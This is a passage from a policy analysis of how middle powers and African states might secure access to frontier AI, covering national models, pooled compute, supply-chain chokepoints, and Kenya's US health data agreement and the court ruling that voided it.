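The two variables are connected, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the cheap models are always seven months behind the best ones. If capability doubles once a year, the best models are 1.5 times as capable as the cheap ones. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking in February 2026, they are 2.8 times as capable. Faster progress can therefore move a country towards Chokepoint World even if the lag in months does not grow.

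Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend steps that help in several scenarios, since nobody knows which one will happen. They think leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost all of these scenarios.

### National models

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the national AI programmes of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty in AI is unrealistic for most nations. India's budget shows why. In 2024 it approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its AI mission, which subsidises chips for researchers and start-ups and pays for Indian models. At its planned rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in nine days.

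South Korea has achieved more than its resources would suggest. Its government supports several groups of companies that compete to build a national model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the South Korean science ministry's count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese models. Four more joined the list in the first half of 2026, though none is as good as the best American or Chinese models.

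Japan has chosen the narrower goal of developing models for robots and factories, through a company called Noetra that has investment from 44 companies and organisations. Japanese manufacturers have decades of data from their machines that American labs cannot download. With federated training, they can pool this data without revealing it to competitors, because each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model.

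Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each costs $50,000, the chips alone will come to about $1.4 billion. A national model protects a country if it loses access to foreign models, but the United States could still restrict later sales of the chips it needs.

### Pooling money and computing power

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. The EU and its member states will provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, for a total of about $35 billion. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. That is an average of $140 billion each, so the European programme equals about three months of an average company's spending in this group.

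A gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs very roughly $40 billion to $50 billion to build and equip. At that price, the seven sites together would draw less than a gigawatt, under half of what OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025. The first sites are due to open around mid-2028.

A joint project to build frontier models would cost far more. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. Each year's share would be about 0.6 per cent of the annual output of the G7 countries other than the United States, so they could afford it. But they would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case, and would face American pressure and opposition at home. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

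Brookings argues for pooling on a smaller scale, which it calls modular sovereignty. Countries would share the things that need scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, and each would control its own applications. Europe would bring money and a large market, Japan its robotics and South Korea its memory chips. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more ambitious and aims to reach the frontier. It proposes that such countries pool specialised data and early training, then bet on research directions where they don't need to match American spending.

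Brookings suggests that middle powers concentrate on supplying hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care which country's law governs the supplier. Competing with China on price would fail, because China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But regulators may reject a Chinese controller for these critical systems, no matter how cheap it is.

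The most practical part of this plan is to use public authorities as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1 per cent of that to shared AI systems would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with its early aircraft orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt to create a common cloud, had no such orders and no single organisation responsible for delivering a product. It spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

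The United States might also object to a European and Japanese project. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's main target was a Chinese organisation, and the department may never have sent it. But the wording could also cover a European and Japanese project, and the United States could put conditions on the chips the project needs.

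### Holding a chokepoint

The Netherlands already has the kind of leverage that Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend, through ASML's lithography machines, and South Korea has it through the memory chips that SK Hynix and Samsung make.

A government can't create such a position quickly. ASML spent more than €6 billion over about 17 years developing its machines, and three of its largest customers helped pay for the work. South Korea's memory industry took even longer to build.

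Middle powers would also find it hard to use their position in the chip supply chain as leverage. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports to Taiwan, chip factories there could keep running the machines they have, although they would eventually need spare parts and engineers. ASML's machines contain an American light source, so Washington could respond by stopping that supply. South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding memory chips, because Nvidia can't finish a new chip without them. But the American company Micron also makes some of this memory, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence.

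A country can weaken a chokepoint by using it, as Japan probably did in its 2019 dispute with South Korea. Japan began to require separate licences for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese firms. The factories kept running, South Korea funded alternative suppliers, and some Japanese firms lost sales. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

Holding a chokepoint was not enough to protect the Netherlands or South Korea in June, when Washington cut off all foreigners and at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. Neither government is known to have threatened to withhold anything, so the episode doesn't show that such a threat would have failed.

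In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argued in early 2025 that ordinary trade ties would be enough as long as AI remained mainly civilian. Leicht expected countries to need stronger leverage once they required near-frontier models to defend themselves and the leading states guarded those models. Brookings disagrees about how to use that leverage, warning that using European, Japanese and South Korean supplies to apply pressure would provoke the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

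Britain has no comparable product. *Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the London think tank IPPR, finds that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, even with ambitious reform. It recommends that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models rather than seek full independence or simply accept the best terms on offer. It also recommends that Britain keep control where it can and combine its strengths with those of other middle powers until together they are indispensable. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also favours small groups with complementary strengths.

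Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain could start by using its Sovereign AI Fund to back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth, who would build shared tools that no single ally could afford. Britain's AI Security Institute may already provide some leverage, since Washington soon dropped its request that American companies withhold new models from the institute.

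### Adopting AI quickly

Middle powers could instead leave frontier development to others and concentrate on using the results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that these countries don't need to win the race to build frontier AI, which they were always going to lose, because they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* likewise recommends that they import American frontier systems.

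The United Arab Emirates is the leading example of a middle power trying to secure access to AI. Microsoft estimates that about 64 per cent of the country's working-age population used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 28 per cent in the United States. These figures count anyone who used AI at all, so they don't measure whether it has improved hospitals or armed forces.

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks adoption could also protect access, because the more a country uses a company's models, the more revenue the company loses by cutting it off. It adds that most of the workers, factories and other resources that AI needs to be useful are outside the United States, so much of the economic benefit should arise there too. This gives companies a reason to keep serving foreign customers, but it restrains governments less. In June, the US government made Anthropic stop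 serving its foreign customers, although the company would gladly have kept them.

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks that combining Europe's industrial data with American frontier models would worsen Europe's dependence. In Caffarra (2026), *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, she calls one such plan "a recipe for further capture". Her warning is strongest where a factory's data accumulates in a supplier's own system and the factory's staff learn only that system. A factory that keeps its data in a standard format and regularly tests a second model can adopt AI quickly and still switch suppliers.

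### Access by contract or treaty

The United Arab Emirates has also bargained for access. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, including Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI and its partners. In return, it promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42, the Emirati company building the site, had already sold Chinese investments and removed Chinese equipment to win American trust.

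According to Chatham House, a country that aligns with a superpower gets the best technology quickly without paying for all the research behind it. But it has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to adopt the superpower's standards even where they conflict with its own preferences.

Forethought suggests that other countries offer to host data centres in exchange for guaranteed use of frontier models. An AI company might welcome the offer, since foreign sites would strengthen its position against its own government. But a company can't promise to defy an export order. A treaty would bind the US government, but governments usually keep a right to suspend such commitments for national security. A president might invoke that right in the circumstances the treaty was meant to cover.

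A stronger guarantee would be a copy of the model on servers that the buyer controls. The Pentagon had such copies of Claude, so Anthropic couldn't withdraw them during their dispute. If a middle power with a similar arrangement were cut off, it would lose access to future versions but could keep using the one it had. American officials would be reluctant to license such copies because a spy might steal the model. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a state that expects AI to decide wars will guard its best systems even from third parties. If Washington comes to expect this, it will become less willing to license local copies just as middle powers want them more.

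### If progress is fast

The plans from Brookings and IPPR would leave middle powers well behind the frontier. Brookings acknowledges this and estimates that its programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely sources of funding can supply only tens of billions. Noetra's roadmap puts its first broad model around fiscal year 2028 and its main robotics model around 2030.

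Such timetables are reasonable if AI improves slowly. But if AI's hacking skills kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would increase about thirtyfold between the EU's call for bids in July 2026 and the opening of the first gigafactories. A shared model trained there could be useful in a hospital but still be far too weak to protect the hospital's network from attackers using the newest AI.

RAND has modelled how a lead in AI could become permanent. Better AI and wider use bring in money and hardware, which the leader reinvests in still better AI. Under some conditions competitors converge, but under others the gap grows until neither policy changes nor market competition can close it. The model cannot predict which conditions will hold. So far, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. If the feedback became strong, though, a modest pooled effort by middle powers would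 come too late to restore equality. It could still help them bargain for access and keep essential services running.

### Which strategies would have helped in June

The June order was a fairly mild test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and foreigners could still use older American models. A country that had lost every American model would have needed one it could run on its own computers.

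| Strategy | Example and cost | First days of a cut-off | After several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model | India; about $1.25 billion over five years | Some help, with a weaker model | Some help, but it needs chips to improve |
| Shared projects | EU gigafactories; about €30 billion | None before 2028 | Potentially useful once built |
| Chokepoint | Dutch lithography; over €6 billion and 17 years | Little, except as a deterrent | Potentially strong, with a risk of retaliation |
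| Rapid adoption | United Arab Emirates; greater dependence | Harmful unless users can switch models | Lost sales put pressure on suppliers |
| Guaranteed access | Stargate UAE; matching investment in the United States | Little, without a local copy | Grounds for negotiation |

The quickest help would have come from an open-weight model already installed on local servers. The best such model in June, Kimi K2.6, was about as good as the leading models of late September 2025. That would have been enough for most office work and much of the search for software flaws, which older models already did well. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, though still a form of dependence. By August, Cloutier and colleagues judged newer Chinese open models capable of many of the programming tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's business.

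To prepare this fallback, a ministry needs a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips and staff who have practised the switch. Nearly all middle powers could do this within a year, while few could have a gigafactory or a chokepoint ready in that time. The fallback would protect them less and less if a cut-off lasted years, because the installed model would age and attackers would get better ones. A country would then need either new models from China or something that Washington wanted badly enough to trade for access.

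## African states: computing power, health data and a say in the rules

Many African governments have health data and virus samples that the United States wants, though few have a chip industry or an AI lab to bargain with. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 25 African states that have signed health funding agreements with the US since December 2025. The US asked many of them for health data or virus samples in return. On 8 December 2026 a Kenyan court struck down the first of these agreements.

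African states are behind in several ways, but a state that is behind in one is not always behind in the others. A country without AI data centres can rent computing power abroad. A government that needs money urgently may be unable to hold out for a good price for its valuable data. Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the UN has no authority over the companies that build frontier models.

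### Where the AI data centres are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins divide countries by the AI computing power on their territory. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training advanced models, the "Compute South" has chips suited mainly to running them, and the remaining countries have neither. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, the team checked the customer websites of nine large cloud companies and found AI data centres in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the data centres, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

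Reports of the research differ slightly. The consultancy Deloitte reports 34 countries, 24 of them with computing power suited to training. The websites list only what customers can rent, so the method misses private clusters and national supercomputers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a handful of AI data centres in Africa.

Africa also has few ordinary data centres. It has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data centre capacity, according to Business Report's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025). The World Bank found that in June 2025 the world's low-income countries, most of which are African, had less than 0.1 per cent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space. The United States had 20,000 times as many servers per person as these countries.

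The World Bank also notes that countries can easily buy computing power from abroad, so a government should weigh the cost of a local data centre against the benefits. But renting is harder for Africans than for Europeans. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) cite payment systems that foreign cloud companies do not accept, unstable exchange rates, and data laws that make it harder for African countries to share facilities. Between June 2023 and early 2024, the Nigerian naira lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar, so a Nigerian company renting chips at a fixed dollar price would have ended up paying roughly three times as much in naira.

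A country can host a data centre without controlling it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The US government could give those companies orders even about chips exported years ago. Chinese equipment is one alternative. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* mentions reported talks between African policymakers and Huawei about fitting existing data centres with Chinese chips.

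### What Kenya agreed to share

Kenya and the United States signed the *Cooperation Framework* on 4 December 2025, along with a separate data sharing agreement. The data agreement covers "aggregate-level data", according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. This means totals, such as the number of malaria cases in a county, rather than patients' files. Kenya would supply the data for seven years, two years longer than the US funding would last, and give American officials logins to some of its systems. But Kenya might restrict access if Washington cut the funding, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*.

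*Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) credits the agreement with several safeguards. Kenya keeps ownership of the data, Kenyan law prevails in a dispute, and the United States may use the data only for the agreement's purposes. Kenya will withhold personal records "to the maximum extent practical", which leaves room for exceptions. Maleche and Wafula, who work for the Kenyan health rights group KELIN, mainly object that Kenya has no clear way to check what the United States does with the data, a situation they call ownership without control.

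Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a dashboard shows new HIV diagnoses each month by clinic, sex and age group, and a village clinic reports one case among girls aged 15 to 19. A neighbour who knows which girl visited the clinic that month can guess her status. Statisticians usually prevent this by hiding very small numbers.

Kenya was more cautious about biological samples. In its template for these agreements, the US asked for 25 years of sharing, but Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya did not sign a specimen-sharing agreement. In the framework, the two governments state only that they intend to continue testing specimens and sharing data on the pathogens they find, subject to Kenyan law.

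### What Kenya would have received

The United States planned to provide about $1.6 billion over five years, while Kenya would raise its own health spending by about $850 million. The totals in the table are sums of the yearly amounts in the framework's appendix.

| Purpose | Planned US funding, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Strategic assistance, such as technical help and reforms | $748 million |
| Medicines, tests, mosquito nets and laboratory supplies | $260 million |
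| Programme management | $239 million |
| Data systems | $175 million |
| Health and laboratory workers | $89 million |
| Disease surveillance and outbreak response | $23 million |

Overheads and audits account for most of the rest. Annual funding would fall from $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030, as Kenya took over the costs. If Kenya did not raise its own spending as planned, the United States would cut its contribution by the amount of the shortfall.

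Kenya needed the money because it had about 1.3 million people on HIV treatment and American funds paid for more than 28,000 health workers. The Trump administration had dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, earlier in 2025, so refusing the new agreement would not have brought back the old programmes.

The framework also gave the United States influence that had little to do with data. Kenya planned to accept US Food and Drug Administration approval as a basis for authorising medicines, vaccines and tests. The two governments would help American companies set up in Kenya and build "American standards for data governance" into its health systems. Such standards may outlast any single data transfer, because hospitals buy compatible equipment and train staff to use it.

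### The links to AI and security

The framework mentions AI several times, always as a tool for Kenya's own health system. It includes plans for software to help clinicians make decisions, and for AI to monitor for outbreaks and forecast how much medicine the country will need.

African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) argues that Washington increasingly ties aid to data that American companies can use to train AI models. Kenya's documents do not support this, since they neither mention training American models nor allow the United States to use the data for other purposes. The data would also suit only some kinds of AI. Monthly totals could help train a model that forecasts malaria, but not one that reads chest X-rays, which would need the images and a doctor's diagnosis for each.

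However, the agreement may be weak on AI. In JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), the legal researcher Shirley Genga points out that it does not cover AI's ability to identify people in anonymous data, or who controls what a model has learned. Deleting the original data does not remove what the model learned from it.

The clearest security interest in the documents is protection from disease. The US State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) aims to "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores". The United States has left the World Health Organization (WHO), which used to pass it information from other countries, so it now has to get that information directly. Kenya would aim to detect an outbreak within seven days and tell Washington within one more day. If cases double every week, a warning that arrives three weeks earlier comes when there are one-eighth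 as many cases. The documents mention no military or intelligence use.

### What the courts decided

A senator, Okiya Omtatah, and the Consumer Federation of Kenya took the government to court within days of the signing, objecting that it had consulted neither the public nor parliament. The federation also argued that Kenyan courts could not recall or oversee data once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). The High Court suspended the agreement in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026.

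On 8 December 2026 Judge Patricia Nyaundi declared both the framework and the data agreement void. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) cites failures of public participation, transparency and accountability as the grounds. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that the court also refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days.

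The framework states that it is not an international agreement and creates no legal rights or obligations, but the judge treated it as a binding agreement that the government could not make without consulting the public. Calling a deal a statement of intentions is therefore not enough to avoid such scrutiny in Kenya.

Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, said the government would appeal the ruling but obey it in the meantime, and that treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria would continue (allAfrica, *Kenya to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health Deal Unconstitutional*, 2026). The United States' decision on whether to keep paying without the data agreement would show how much it values the data.

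### How other African governments responded

Nigeria accepted much broader terms on specimens. It must begin sending them within five days of an American request unless the two sides agree otherwise, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026). Zambia held out for most of 2026 and signed on 8 October, after the United States dropped the clauses on specimens and patient data, according to Zimba's *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026). Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the data terms and will get no money, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal* (2026).

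| Country | Planned US funding over five years | Terms on data and samples | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $1.6 billion | Health totals for seven years; no specimen-sharing agreement | Void, pending appeal |
| Nigeria | $2.08 billion | Specimens and genetic data on request | Signed |
| Zambia | $1.52 billion | Clauses removed | Signed |
| Zimbabwe | None | Rejected | No agreement |
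| Ghana | None | Rejected | No agreement |

Zambia's agreement suggests that Washington did not always need the data badly enough to abandon a deal over it. Zambia will get about $14 per person a year, while Kenya's agreement offered about $6. The comparison is rough, because HIV is more common in Zambia and health needs affect the amounts. *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* (Motsoeneng, 2026) notes that Zambia got better terms than its neighbours but still has to settle a minerals deal with Washington. Its government says that the health agreement has no link to minerals, but Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer, which may have given it bargaining power that Zimbabwe and Ghana lacked in these talks.

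Some governments improved the details of their agreements. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) compared seven specimen agreements with the American template, which lets the US government pass samples to up to ten outside partners, such as drug companies. Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique won a promise that Washington would tell them who had received their samples. But their agreements also dropped the limit of ten partners, which gives these countries less control over how widely their samples are shared.

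### The comparison with colonial extraction

*The Costs of Connection* (2019), by the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, argues that the mass collection of personal data continues colonialism by other means. In their view, companies treat records of people's lives as theirs for the taking, as colonial powers treated land and minerals, and use those records to make products that they sell back to the same people.

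Critics of the health agreements make a similar argument. Ayoade Alakija, a Nigerian health envoy, called them "a recolonisation of our health system". Nick Mangwana, a senior Zimbabwean official, said his country would supply raw materials for research with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines or treatments. The template supports Mangwana's complaint. It promises only to "prioritize" a supplier country once the United States has met its own needs, and only for products based "primarily" on that country's samples. A vaccine may combine material from several countries, so a company could say it was not based primarily on any one country's samples.

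Unlike a country that sells its copper, Kenya would still have its records after sharing them, and could share them with others. But a country that has already given away its samples has less to offer the next buyer. Withholding data also has a drawback. African Business cites an estimate by the German development agency GIZ that only 2 per cent of the world's AI training data comes from Africa, which makes models less reliable for African patients.

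The strongest reply to the colonial comparison is that independent governments negotiated these terms in exchange for medicines their people need. Kenya refused to sign a specimen agreement, Zambia removed the clauses it disliked, and Ghana and Zimbabwe withdrew from negotiations. The Institute for Security Studies' *Trump's African health strategy falters* advises African governments to consider their alternatives before rejecting the strategy. Alberto Lemma of the think tank ODI Global thinks African states are increasingly well placed to negotiate because falling aid has forced them to fund more of their own health care. He suggests they bargain together and ask for AI tools and training in return for data.

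This reply is more convincing for governments than for their citizens. Kenya's ministers knew what they were signing, but they had not published the text, and the patients whose records it covered had no say, which is what the High Court objected to. The bargain was also unequal, since Kenya risked losing HIV treatment while the United States risked losing some early warnings. African governments can refuse such a relationship, so "colonial" overstates it, but two of those that refused lost the funding.

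Indonesia showed that a poorer country can use virus samples to change international rules. In 2006, when it was the country worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, it stopped sending samples to the WHO's network because it had no assurance of getting the vaccines companies made from them. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework meant to give affected countries better access to vaccines. Indonesia had leverage because vaccine makers urgently needed its samples. A country that withholds ordinary health statistics has less leverage because they are less scarce.

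### Weak cyber defences

A country that cannot protect its data may lose it without agreeing to share it. In 2023 Reuters reported that Chinese hackers had spent years breaking into Kenyan ministries and the president's office, apparently in part to learn about Kenya's debts to China. China denied it. A lender that knows how soon a borrower will run out of money can negotiate tougher terms, so such theft can directly increase the lender's influence over the borrower.

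Health systems are vulnerable too. In June 2024 hackers attacked South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service and deleted some of its backups. Public hospitals lost electronic access to test results, and laboratories had to phone doctors with urgent results.

Kenya plans to install its health records system, TaifaCare, in 8,000 clinics and hospitals by 2028 and connect it to a national exchange. Doctors will find records more easily, but a hacker who breaks in may also reach far more of them. Genga notes that the data agreement made Kenya alone responsible for keeping the data secure. Few people outside Kenya have reason to look for flaws in TaifaCare, and none of the countries named in June as having access to Anthropic's Mythos was African. Kenyan defenders can still search the code with open-weight models, if they have the staff to check the findings and repair the flaws.

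Cyber defences also vary widely within Africa. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Tanzania and Mauritius in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index. The index grades laws, agencies and training, so it shows how seriously a government takes the problem, but not whether its networks would withstand an attack.

### Whether AI widens income gaps

The best-known forecast of a widening gap between rich and poor countries comes from *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper. It models the world economy, allowing for differences in how much of each country's work AI can affect, how ready the country is to use AI, and how easily it can get the technology and data. AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access in poorer countries would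 reduce the difference but probably not remove it.

The result is largely due to the kinds of work people do. In 2024, an earlier IMF study estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 per cent in low-income ones, where more people farm or trade in markets. AI would therefore displace fewer workers in low-income countries, but it would also help fewer of them become more productive.

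If AI raises incomes faster in rich countries than in poor ones, the gap between them will widen more in dollars than as a ratio. Suppose AI raises income by 5 per cent in a country with $50,000 per person and by 2 per cent in one with $1,000. The first gains $2,500 per person and the second $20, but the ratio between their incomes rises only from 50 to about 51.5. The gap would widen far more if AI improved research and industry as quickly as some forecasters expect, because the rich country's advantage would then compound.

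The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, expects the AI market to grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. Its 2025 technology report found that 100 companies, mainly American and Chinese, did 40 per cent of the world's corporate research and development. These figures suggest that a few countries will earn most of the profits from selling AI. They are weaker evidence of who will benefit from using it, since a clinic may save many lives with a service that costs a few dollars a day.

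The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could widen the gap between poorer and richer countries after decades in which it narrowed. The report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, where it estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth. Countries with poor electricity supplies, internet access and skills would gain less. Much of Africa has the same problems, but the growth estimate may not apply there.

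Trials in Africa show that cheap AI can help. In 2024, secondary school pupils in Edo State, Nigeria, used an American chatbot after school for six weeks, guided by teachers. World Bank researchers found that these pupils then scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than other pupils, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. Some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons, which the other pupils did not have.

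In 2025, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without one. OpenAI stands to gain from such results. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

Another experiment gave several hundred Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no effect on business performance. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse. A country may therefore catch up with richer ones while inequality grows among its people.

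### What the UN's AI bodies can do

UNCTAD counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that belonged to none of seven major international initiatives on governing AI, while the G7 countries belonged to all seven. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to a wider range of countries. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year, without telling governments what to do.

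Governments, companies and other groups can discuss that evidence at the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The Assembly excluded military AI from the work of both bodies, so they cannot consider systems such as Maven.

African states have 54 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, but those votes give them no power over a frontier developer. The UN scientific panel cannot demand access to an unreleased model, as a national regulator might, and the UN dialogue cannot stop a company from releasing one. Only the governments of countries where the developers operate could give either body such powers, and the United States is opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected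 any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The panel can still be useful to a government that has no AI testers and would otherwise depend on developers' claims.

African states may have more influence over the rules for sharing pathogens, because vaccine makers need their samples. In talks at the WHO, an African-led group has proposed keeping samples and genetic data under the control of the countries that supply them, or of hosts they choose. Anyone wanting to use them would first have to accept common terms. In an emergency, manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments, half as donations and half at cost, for distribution according to need.

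The United States is not taking part in those talks. At least 11 African governments have already signed separate specimen agreements with it. A drug company that can get the same samples from Washington will have less reason to accept the African terms.
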